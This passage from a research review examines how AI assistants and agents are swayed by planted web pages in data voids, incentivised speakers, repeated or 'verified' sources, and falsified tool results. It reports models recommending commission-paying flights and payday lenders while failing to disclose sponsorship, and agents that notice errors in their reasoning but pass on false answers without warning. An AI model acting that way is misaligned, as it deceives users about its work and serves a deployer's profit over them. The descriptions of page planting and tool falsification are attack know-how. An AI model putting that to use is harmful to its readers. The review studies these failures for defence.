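The main experiment by Guerra and colleagues tested the most favourable conditions for planting a claim: a *data void*, or a subject on which the web has little or no reliable information. The researchers devised 56 data voids, including made-up technical terms and false claims about real events, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They confirmed that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about the subjects, then published a single page on each. The pages looked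 like ordinary articles and contained no hidden instructions.

Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers (31%). In 144 of these the assistant repeated its content and linked to it, in five it repeated the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the page among its sources. Of the 149 answers that repeated planted content, 109 (73.2%) gave no warning, such as a note that no other source confirmed the claim.

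The tone of the question affected the warnings more than it affected whether the page appeared. The table combines the three assistants' answers, 168 for each tone.

| Tone of the question | Answers in which the planted page appeared | Share with a warning, among answers repeating its content | Answers repeating its content without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
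| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

The differences in the first column could be due to chance (p = 0.07), though Guerra and colleagues could rule out large effects. The effect on warnings was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The last column combines the two measures. Scepticism reduced unqualified repetition from 25% of answers to 15%, which suggests that it is more useful than the researchers' main result implies. It was still far from a complete defence, and results differed between models. With a sceptical question, ChatGPT gave a warning in 54% of the answers that repeated planted content, but Gemini did so in only 29%.

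Where a page was hosted mattered much more than its tone. Planted pages appeared in 56% of answers when they were on a website more than six years old, and in 29% when they were on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google. Pages on new sites that the researchers didn't submit never appeared. Each group covered different subjects, and the older website had existing links from other sites and automatic indexing, so the figures don't isolate the effect of age. ChatGPT used the new, submitted sites slightly more often than the old one. Still, the overall pattern suggests that renting space on an established website could help a company reach AI assistants as well as search users.

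The pages' writing style made no detectable difference. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 pages the evidence-like features that had done well in their earlier comparison and left those features out of the other ten. They could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not a smaller effect. One explanation is that style helps a page beat competing pages, which don't exist in a data void.

The 31% figure applies only to people who already ask about the planted subject. Guerra and colleagues use the example of an invented supplement called Ulvexa. A parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe may get the seller's page, but their experiment doesn't cover a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children. The seller first has to make customers aware of the name. The experiment also used free versions of the assistants available in early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

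A scanner's operator can easily make up a name for the problem it reports. Suppose the scanner reports that the shop owner's machine has "ledger drift", one such name, and her agent searches the web to check. If the only page about ledger drift belongs to the operator, the search adds no evidence of an infection. The page would exist whether or not her machine was infected, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of infection stays at the 7.7% that followed the inflated alarm.

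Copying the scanner's wording into the search could make this worse. When Guerra and colleagues added phrases from the planted pages to their neutral questions, those pages appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%. An agent would do better to search for something the operator didn't name, such as the suspicious file or the symptom in ordinary words. It should also notice when every page it finds traces back to one company.

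Searches about new security flaws may be especially open to this kind of manipulation. Planted pages tied to recent events were the most likely to appear, perhaps because search engines favour new pages and reliable sources haven't yet covered those events. Similarly, for a few hours after a software flaw is announced, the firms selling a fix may have written most of what an agent can find.

Google Search used to show warning banners on some searches with poor results. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found that the banners were erratic. Of 301 searches that produced a low-quality banner in October 2023, 154 no longer did in March 2024, while 74 others had gained one. Google later discontinued these banners. Even a reliable banner would help an agent only if the search tool included it in its output.

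### Ten links and one answer

Optimising for AI answers, like SEO, means writing pages with a machine in mind, but it can take less work. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network of content made for AI answers, spammers who want a high search rank usually have to run or break into websites and build links between them. They then rely on many apparently independent pages to persuade human readers. AI answers open what *GEOHunter* calls "a path that needs no reader at all", and in a data void, where little else has been published on a topic, one page can be enough to influence the answer.

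A network could still be useful to a seller, because an assistant may treat five pages as five sources even if one company wrote them all. Guerra and colleagues planted only one page per subject, but suggest that several could appear to agree. Trusting that agreement would be the same mistake as trusting two scanners without knowing that one company runs both.

People looking at a page of search results can see that eight of the ten links lead to shops, company blogs or forums. An assistant that combines those pages into one paragraph removes that clue. People may not make much use of it, though. Bevendorff and colleagues cite research showing that German search users know little about SEO, and many people probably don't read past the first few results. An agent could do better, since it can open all ten pages in seconds and compare what their publishers sell, but the user can't easily tell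 whether it did.

The assistants in the data-void study usually gave a link when they repeated planted content. A reader who followed it could have seen that the source was an unfamiliar website with no support elsewhere. But an agent that finishes a task by buying a subscription may leave the user only a receipt. If the agent chose the product from a "best of" list, the user would have to ask for the source or check the agent's record to find out.

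AI answers may also change which sellers make money. If an assistant repeats an affiliate's recommendation without the link, the affiliate earns nothing, but the manufacturer still gets the sale. AI answers could therefore give affiliates less reason to publish reviews and companies more reason to publish lists that favour themselves. DEJAN's example fits this prediction, but one conversation can't confirm it.

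### Cause and effect in live systems

Most of this evidence comes from observing search engines and assistants that outsiders can't control, so it is hard to say why a page succeeded. For example, Bevendorff and colleagues found a correlation between high rank and affiliate marketing. Affiliates may put more effort into SEO because a high rank earns them money. But a website that already ranks well also has more to gain from adding affiliate links, so the rank may have come first. Or search engines may favour long, well-structured pages, which affiliates happen to write. All three could produce the correlation, but affiliate income is the reason for the high rank only in the first.

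Changes over time are also hard to explain. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had cracked down on spam or Google's updates had driven the spammers out of business. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a set of measurements of visibility in search and AI answers, couldn't separate the effect of the work on the website from the effects of Google's spam updates or the gradual indexing of new pages. One spam update fell within the period of fastest growth it recorded, and another came on the day traffic peaked.

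Measuring search results can also change them. *User First Intelligence* relays trade press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered pages to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. Estimates range from 5% to 20% of the pages such programs collect. If search engines treat agents' automated queries the same way, an agent might see results that no human user gets, and a researcher checking by hand wouldn't notice.

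Planting a page avoids some of these problems. Guerra and colleagues invented the facts they planted, so an assistant that repeated one must have got it from their page. They also asked every assistant about the same pages in every tone, which makes the comparisons between tones and between assistants fairer than those between old and new websites. But they didn't vary whether a page's publisher had something to sell, so their results can't show whether an assistant that recognised a seller's page would believe it less.

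## Experiments on whether models discount interested speakers

Wu and colleagues tested language models by keeping a recommendation the same and changing only what the speaker stood to gain from it. They compared the models' responses with the rational model of vigilance. The models did well in the first of three experiments. In the second, some did well and others badly, and in the third, which used real adverts, they did badly.

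### Advice and a spied answer

The first experiment tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to give them. Two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in pictures. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and player 2 gets hard ones with the same answers. After a first guess, player 2 sees a number from player 1 and can revise the guess. The number is either player 1's advice or player 1's own answer, which player 2 has "spied". The spied answer is more reliable, because player 1 might give bad advice on purpose when only the better player wins a reward.

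GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, shifted their answers further towards one they had seen by spying on another player than towards one given as advice. They also shifted further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it, and this difference was larger than in people. Both models can therefore take a speaker's motives into account, at least when the rules of a game state them.

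Reasoning step by step before answering made the models easier to influence. In three of four cases, models that did so moved more than 60% of the way to player 1's number, while people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for a spied answer. A larger shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since player 1 had the easier pictures and the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people. But the result suggests that letting an agent think for longer won't automatically make it more sceptical.

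### Sixteen speakers

The second experiment gave models the finance, property and medicine scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had given people. Each scenario had four kinds of speaker, each with four possible incentives, for 16 combinations. Each model rated the recommended option after hearing from each speaker. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each kind of speaker and how much each incentive was worth to the speaker.

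Wu and colleagues applied the rational model to the trust and incentive ratings to calculate how much each recommendation should have influenced the language model. They then correlated these values with each recommendation's actual influence.

| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
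| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The three small models in the bottom half of the table did poorly, and so did the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which developers train to work through a problem at length. DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different results from two roles. Its correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when a user had received the recommendation and asked for help. In the second role, its ratings did not reflect who was speaking or what they would earn. An agent is partly in both roles, because it reads a tool's output itself but decides on someone else's behalf.

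The experiment made the speakers' motives easy to notice. Each scenario stated the payment in dollars, and the model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, so it could compare a friend who earned nothing with a stranger who earned $1,000. By contrast, the shop owner's agent usually sees one scan report, with no mention of what the operator earns from repairs.

### What the correlations measure

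GPT-4o's correlation of 0.91 measures how closely its ratings rise and fall with its own stated trust in the way the rational model predicts. It isn't the percentage of products GPT-4o was right about, because the products were hypothetical and had no right answers. A model that trusted swindlers and believed them accordingly could score just as well.

A high correlation also doesn't show that a model discounts biased advice enough. Suppose the correct chance of infection after an alarm is 5%, 8% or 11%, depending on which of three scanners raised it, and an agent estimates 45%, 48% and 51%. Its estimates correlate perfectly with the correct values, but the $300 repair is worth buying only if the chance of infection is above 15%, so the agent would wrongly buy it after every alarm.

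The design also can't distinguish the rational model from a simpler habit of discounting every paid speaker. Oktar and colleagues could distinguish the two in people only by aligning the speaker's reward with the customer's, and Wu and colleagues didn't include that condition. It is therefore unclear whether language models would trust a paid speaker more when the payment depends on good advice.

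### Real adverts

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos for products such as NordVPN and the nutrition brand AG1. They removed the brand and product names so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal, each in a separate conversation.

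The correlation with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". This raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of language model and prompt, significantly in eight, and the average rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The highest correlation was GPT-4o's, at 0.31, so the rational model accounted for about a tenth of the variation in its ratings.

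Models did worse with long adverts, even with the reminder. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest quarter, and in the other two it was zero for both. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts models from the speaker's motives. If so, a scan report with hundreds of entries could also distract an agent. But the researchers compared different adverts rather than long and short versions of the same ones, and the longer adverts may have contained more real information about the product.

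The drop from the second experiment to the third probably exaggerates how much worse the models became at discounting. All 300 channels had a sponsor, so their incentives may have differed much less than $0 and $1,000 do, and incentives that hardly vary can't explain much of the variation in ratings. A model could sensibly give every product the same low rating because every transcript was an advert, and its ratings wouldn't correlate with anything. Adverts also contain good reasons to rate one product above another, such as what each one does. The low correlations therefore show that trust and incentives did little to explain which products the models preferred, but not that the models believed the adverts.

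### Newer models and a salesperson's assurances

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Studies of newer models have used other tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) comes closest to testing a seller's claims. It used 100 sales-call transcripts from a benchmark. The sales representative says in every call that the order can be installed in time, and in 76 calls that it fits the customer's budget. According to the company's price list and installation policy, 31 of these 176 assurances are false. Seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6, read only the transcripts and had to list what was wrong with each deal. They missed 87% to 97% of the problems that the representative had denied.

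A model that completely ignored the representative would have done no better, so this result doesn't necessarily show gullibility. The representative gave the assurance about timing in every call, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and left the chance of a timing problem at 12%. The assurance about the budget was no more informative, as the order was too expensive in 19 of the 76 calls with the assurance (25%) and in four of the 24 without it (17%). Each problem was therefore unlikely in any given call, and the best guess was to leave it off the list. Balakavi acknowledges that the study can't isolate the effect of the representative's claims.

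Some models reported too many problems when they were given the company's records. GPT-4o began to report budget and timing problems in deals that had none, which cut its share of fully correct answers from 53% to 20%. Newer models did better in a version of the test that included the price list and four narrow questions. Claude Sonnet 5 got 76% fully right, close to the 80% it reached when ordinary code did the arithmetic.

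*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) more directly tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, such as how many customers a company keeps, and then gave their own. The researchers scored each model's reliance on one source, an analyst, from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst). Disclosing a conflict of interest raised this score by only 0.018 on average. A plausible description of the analyst's method, with statistics, raised it by 0.445 when no other source agreed with the analyst.

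The disclosures were easy to miss, though. In one, an analyst who had brought the deal to the firm says only that this is the "same model I built when I sourced them". Some of the remarks weren't really conflicts of interest, such as one about having presented the work at a conference. The result suggests that models make little use of hints about a source's interests, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a plain statement that the analyst earns a commission.

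### Recognising bad advice and acting on it

Pradhan and Goley's main finding was that models often fail to use a skill they have. In some chats, the analyst's estimate of 75% came with a confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400 accounts. When asked to review the claim by itself, Claude Opus 4.5 spotted the problem every time. When it read the whole chat, it questioned the figure in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. An operator could exploit this by adding "99.97% match" to a report of an invented infection.

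In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in agents that act on advice. They tested six 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best of several second-hand listings while avoiding a scam, and pick the code change that fixes a security flaw. GPT-5 played an outside adviser with secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

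| Task | Number of tasks | Average change in success rate with malicious advice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download | 4 | −50 percentage points |
| Choosing a second-hand listing | 10 | −46 points |
| Fixing a security flaw | 10 | −26 points |

Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Malicious advice cut this to about 31%, and helpful advice raised it to 91%. Agents that did well on their own weren't significantly better at resisting bad advice. Yet when asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), all six models rated the malicious advice negatively on average and the helpful advice positively.

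With only 24 tasks, the figures for individual models are rough. The adviser also knew the right answer and set out to mislead, whereas a commercial operator may exaggerate only enough to make a sale. Because the agents didn't know what the adviser wanted, they had to judge the advice by its content. Still, the ratings suggest that, as a simple precaution, an agent could write down how good a recommended action looks before deciding whether to take it.

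### Government, newspapers and strangers

Agents often know even less about a source's motives than about what kind of source it is. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the kind of source affects the answers of 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model read two tables about the same invented person, building or product. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to made-up sources.

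The models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, and ranked private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers. But when the table from a social media user appeared twice, every model switched from preferring the government's version to preferring the repeated one.

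Repeating a table swayed the models far more than attributing it to a second user. Showing the same user's table twice moved the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points, almost as much as showing matching tables from two different users (34 points). Naming both users above a single table moved it by only 6 points. This is the wrong way round, because a second user might add evidence but a second copy can't. A scan report that mentions the same infection in its headline, summary and list of findings might therefore sway an agent more than one that mentions it once.

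Schuster and colleagues told models that repetition alone shouldn't influence them, which weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model, combined with a reminder about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%. All the models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may be less easily swayed.

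Models can also defer to a source because the text calls it reliable. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), eight models saw a note that "the verified source" gave a certain wrong answer to a trivia question. Seven of them changed 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without the note. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found that 11 models followed wrong endorsements more often when the endorser was described as more expert. Deferring to real experts makes sense, but a tool operator can write "verified" in its own returns without the kind of review a directory might do before awarding a label.

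Models are much worse at telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news site gave a different or matching figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their professional reliability ratings. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, the more reliable one moved models' answers further towards that claim only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

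The sites' popularity influenced the models about twice as much as their reliability did, but both effects were tiny, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Asking models to rate a site before revising their answer raised the correlation with reliability to 0.09. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the professional ones, so, as in the studies of fabricated statistics and malicious advice, the models had information that they did not fully use in their answers.

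However, ignoring the site's name didn't necessarily make the answers worse. Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned true and false figures to sites regardless of their reliability, so a site's reputation couldn't have helped a model identify the true ones. Judging whether a figure was plausible would have worked better, and newer models improved at this. When shown a wrong figure, GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing between sites.

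The two studies of source types may disagree less than they seem to. A model can recognise a government registry from its name, but it needs to know a news site's record to judge its reliability. Schuster and colleagues also showed models conflicting sources side by side, while Ashkinaze and colleagues named one source at a time. The experiments by Wu and colleagues differed in the same way, since the first put 16 speakers in one conversation and the next put only one advert in each conversation. Models may attend more to a source when they can compare it with another, although none of these studies tested that directly.

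Neither study varied commercial interest. A newspaper differs from a stranger on social media in how it earns money, but also in its expertise, its editing and what it loses by being wrong. A preference for institutions could even help a seller that gives its scanner an official-sounding name.

### When the model's own company profits

In all these experiments, the interested party was someone other than the company deploying the model. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when that company has an interest. In the experiment, a flight-booking assistant had standing instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When users asked for a recommendation, the assistant had to choose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper unsponsored one.

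Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight and the assistant knew of a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and on whether the model reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed on average 65% of the time to say that it was sponsored.

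The models seemed to respond more to the company's stated wish than to its profits. Commission rates of 1%, 10% or 20% affected recommendations less consistently than the user's wealth did. Telling models to serve only the customer made most of them recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. In a separate test, users in financial trouble asked for advice from assistants instructed to promote payday lenders when this would benefit the user. Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time.

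Resisting a deployer's interest is a different ability from discounting claims made by a speaker with an interest. The flight assistant could see both prices and knew which airline paid commission, so it had to decide whose interests to put first, not work out whether anyone was misleading it. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. GPT-4o had the highest correlation with the rational model in the 2025 experiment with 16 speakers, but in the later study it interrupted users' bookings with a sponsored flight in 66% to 92% of trials. When it answered without reasoning first, it also left out that flight's price in more than half of those cases.

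Both abilities matter when an agent calls a tool that itself runs on a language model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to persuade shoppers used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, but rarely fabricated claims outright. An agent that checked only the facts in such a response would miss most of the slant.

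The shop owner could also lose money if the company behind her agent earned a commission on repairs and told the agent to promote them. The agent might correctly put the chance of infection at 7.7%, despite the scanner's alarm, and still recommend the $300 repair.

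## Experiments on whether agents accept what a tool returns

In most of the experiments on interested speakers, researchers put the speaker's claim into the prompt. But an agent usually gets a scanner's claim by choosing to call the scanner, and then bases its next steps on the result. Researchers test whether agents believe such results by falsifying what a tool returns and counting how often the falsehood appears in the agent's final answer.

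In an early test, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models, including GPT-4, problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) along with a wrong result from a broken calculator. Accuracy fell by up to 47% from the models' best unaided scores, because the models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did better when only the sign was wrong, and a sentence warning that the tool could make mistakes helped most models. But the researchers had pasted the calculator's output into the prompt, so the models hadn't called the tool themselves.

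### Falsified searches, summaries and sums

In a September 2026 study, Yang and colleagues let 14 models call tools and changed the results before the models received them. The tools were web search, a code executor and a *sub-agent*, a second language model that does part of the agent's task.

In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions and could search repeatedly, wording the queries themselves. Another model rewrote the results to support a fixed wrong answer. Some wrong answers were plausible, such as Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, for the question of who the German chancellor is. Others were misplaced, such as "11", which belonged to a different question, or invented, such as the name Teslan Fengrave.

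In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise three papers or novels at a time without seeing them, but could ask the sub-agent for a five-sentence summary of each. Yang and colleagues either replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. For example, one summary said that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique called convolution instead of attention.

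The code executor ran programs that the agents wrote to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, which was at most 2 for small errors and between 2 and 101 for large ones. In half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the agent repeated the false content in its final answer. A high adoption rate alone doesn't prove that agents trust tools too much, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to use what it finds. The *override rate* is better evidence because it measures adoption only on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

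| Tool and type of falsehood | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, misplaced answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor, small error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor, large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

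All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II when given the falsified results. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but repeated the executor's wrong number on roughly half or more of the problems they could solve.

Agents were best at rejecting answers that looked wrong. They adopted 56% of the small arithmetic errors that kept the right sign but only 15% of those that reversed it. This is limited reassurance about tools run by sellers, because an operator that wants to sell repairs will report a believable fake infection.

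Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four frontier models, using 90 of the questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible wrong answer in 49% to 59% of cases, with override rates of 33% to 40%. These results show that the problem isn't confined to small or cheap models. But each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it, which is too few runs to tell which of the four is most resistant.

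### How harsh the test was

The search test was hard to pass because every search supported the same wrong answer, and the researchers removed the right one wherever they detected it. An agent that searched again would have found what looked like confirmation. It is often sensible for a model to give up what it remembers when five web pages contradict it about a fact that changes, such as who holds an office. But the override rate was almost the same for facts that never change (54%) as for those that change quickly (56%), so the models seem to have made little use of this distinction.

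The arithmetic test was fairer because an agent could have exposed the fault in one step. The executor multiplied every number in a problem by the same factor, so a program that printed 1 would have returned that factor. This is the same kind of check as running a malware scanner on a machine known to be clean.

Results on more realistic tasks varied widely. When agents had to answer questions about long documents from a sub-agent's falsified report, the adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate probably overstates how often agents gave up answers they knew. The questions had four options, and the models got only 40% right without help, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. On arithmetic word problems, both rates were about 21%.

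Errors also accumulate. In another test, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% of these tasks right when both tools returned correct results, and only 20% to 26% when both returned false but plausible ones.

Other researchers have found both similar and lower rates. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Tool Trap*, gave ten models 1,500 research questions. The models adopted false web content in between 28.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 67.7% (Llama 3.1-70B) of cases. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that answer questions about images, using the tools' naturally occurring mistakes. When the agent already had the right answer and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). These agents could compare the tool's output with the image, which may explain why they switched less often.

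### The same claim from a tool and from a user

To test whether the falsehoods were convincing because they came from a tool, Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same content but presented it as information the user had found.

| Source of the falsehood | Adoption rate, from the tool | Adoption rate, from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% |
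| Results of calculations | 40.2% | 1.8% |

The source of search results or summaries made little difference, but the models accepted 40.2% of wrong calculations from the executor and almost none from a user. The six models solved about 86% of the problems on their own and about 97% with a correct figure from the user. They apparently used the user's figure when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, as one would want them to do with a tool.

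The two versions differ in more than the source, though. When models had an executor, the prompt told them to use it, while in the user's version they had no tool to call and could do the sum themselves. A model may have treated the instruction to use the executor as an instruction to accept its result.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the tool-result format. Claude Opus 5 had to name the colour code of a made-up item, and could abstain if it had too little information. When a tool result contained a wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment four days later. It never did so when the wrong code appeared in one of its own earlier messages.

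A third experiment pointed to an explanation other than the authority of tools, which the earlier results had seemed to support strongly. Bronder told the model in advance that it would receive two records, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the text did. A claim therefore doesn't need to come from a tool to be convincing. It may be enough that the task presents it as a record to consult.

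Opus 5 also couldn't tell a wrong code from a right one in these experiments, so following the record was a reasonable guess. The shop owner's agent is in much the same position, because it can redo a sum but can't work out from memory whether her machine is infected. If the owner ran the scan herself and pasted in the report, the agent would probably accept it about as readily as if it had called the scanner.

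### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

An agent that isn't sure about a tool's result can still pass it on with a warning. Yang and colleagues found that when agents adopted false search results or calculations, only 4.2% of their final answers included a warning. More than half of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53% of the search runs in which it adopted a falsehood. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

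The agents often noticed that something was wrong. Nearly all of them called the code executor more often when its results were false than when they were correct, and some wrote down their doubts. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B adopted 355 of the small arithmetic errors. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of these runs and contained the correct value in 259, but none of its final answers included a warning.

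Other models showed fewer signs of doubt. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in 4% of the arithmetic runs and 15% of the search runs for which Yang and colleagues had readable reasoning. But OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, which could leave out a doubt. Unlike the count of correct values, the count of conflicts also includes remarks about rounding or formatting, which makes the Qwen figures somewhat less striking.

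For three models, the researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity that followed the executor's first result. The classifiers distinguished correct from falsified results almost perfectly, so the models contained information about the error even when it didn't affect the answer. Similarly, the models Pradhan and Goley tested spotted impossible statistics when asked to review them but often endorsed the same figures in an ordinary task.

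The answer format may partly explain why warnings were rare on the arithmetic prompts, which required a final line with a number and left no obvious place for a caveat. But warnings were just as rare on the search questions, which had no such requirement, if Muse is excluded.

The shop owner sees only the agent's conclusion, so she doesn't learn of any doubts it leaves out. Suppose the agent notes in its reasoning that the scanner reported an infection without naming a file, but tells her only "Your machine is infected; the repair costs $300". She would have no reason to ask for a second opinion. If the company that runs the agent keeps logs of the agent's reasoning, it could search them for such doubts and find out which tools often cause them.

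### An agent that copies a specialist tool

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) studied a tool that made its own mistakes, rather than one whose returns were deliberately falsified. The tool was a *graph neural network*, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. It used the citations between research papers to assign each paper to one of 40 subjects. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B could consult it before giving its own answer.

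The agent gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation graph shared its subject. Its answers matched those it gave without the tool only 17% to 37% of the time. In a smaller test on Wikipedia articles about computer science, the agent agreed with the network 96% to 100% of the time.

Much of what Wang and Vemuri call blind deference was good judgement, or at least had the same effect. The table gives the share of papers each classified correctly.

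| Share of neighbours with the same subject | Agent without a tool | Network alone | Agent with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% |

The agent was much better off copying the network than relying on itself. A selector that always made the best choice among the network's answer, the agent's unaided answer and a simple lookup of the neighbours' subjects would have scored another 12 to 22 percentage points, but it would need the right answer in advance. Wang and Vemuri estimated that a rule using four signs of uncertainty, such as the network's confidence, could achieve at most about a third of this gain.

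The lookup alone reached 81% for papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, compared with the network's 71%. That is weak evidence against the agent, because the agent that could consult the network didn't have the lookup tool.

A better reason to call the deference blind is that the agent rarely looked for warning signs. It could make up to six calls, and one available call returned a score meant to flag papers the network had probably misclassified. In 83% of cases the agent made a single call, read the subject and stopped. If a malware scanner offered a log showing how it reached its result, an agent with this habit would probably not open it.

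### Do stronger models copy more or less?

Agreement with the network rose from 60% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% for one with 3 billion and 98% for one with 7 billion. Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more. Yang and colleagues, however, found that larger models generally adopted fewer falsehoods. For example, the version of Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters adopted 61% of the replaced claims in summaries, and the version with 31 billion adopted 23%.

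These results are compatible because they measure different things. Agreement counts a tool's correct answers as well as its wrong ones, so it rises when a model learns to use a good tool properly. The weakest model that could use the network often disagreed with it, mainly because the model made mistakes, and its accuracy was 12 to 28 points lower than the network's. The adoption rate counts only false returns, and it falls when a model knows enough to recognise them.

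The models also differed in size. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the network study had 7 billion parameters, while the smallest model of known size in the other study had 12 billion. Deference may rise as models learn to use tools, then fall once they know enough to catch errors. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, found something like this rise. When a model's own answer was right and its tool-based answer was wrong, three weaker models almost never chose the tool-based answer, while four larger ones, including GPT-4o, chose it in 36% to 44% of cases.

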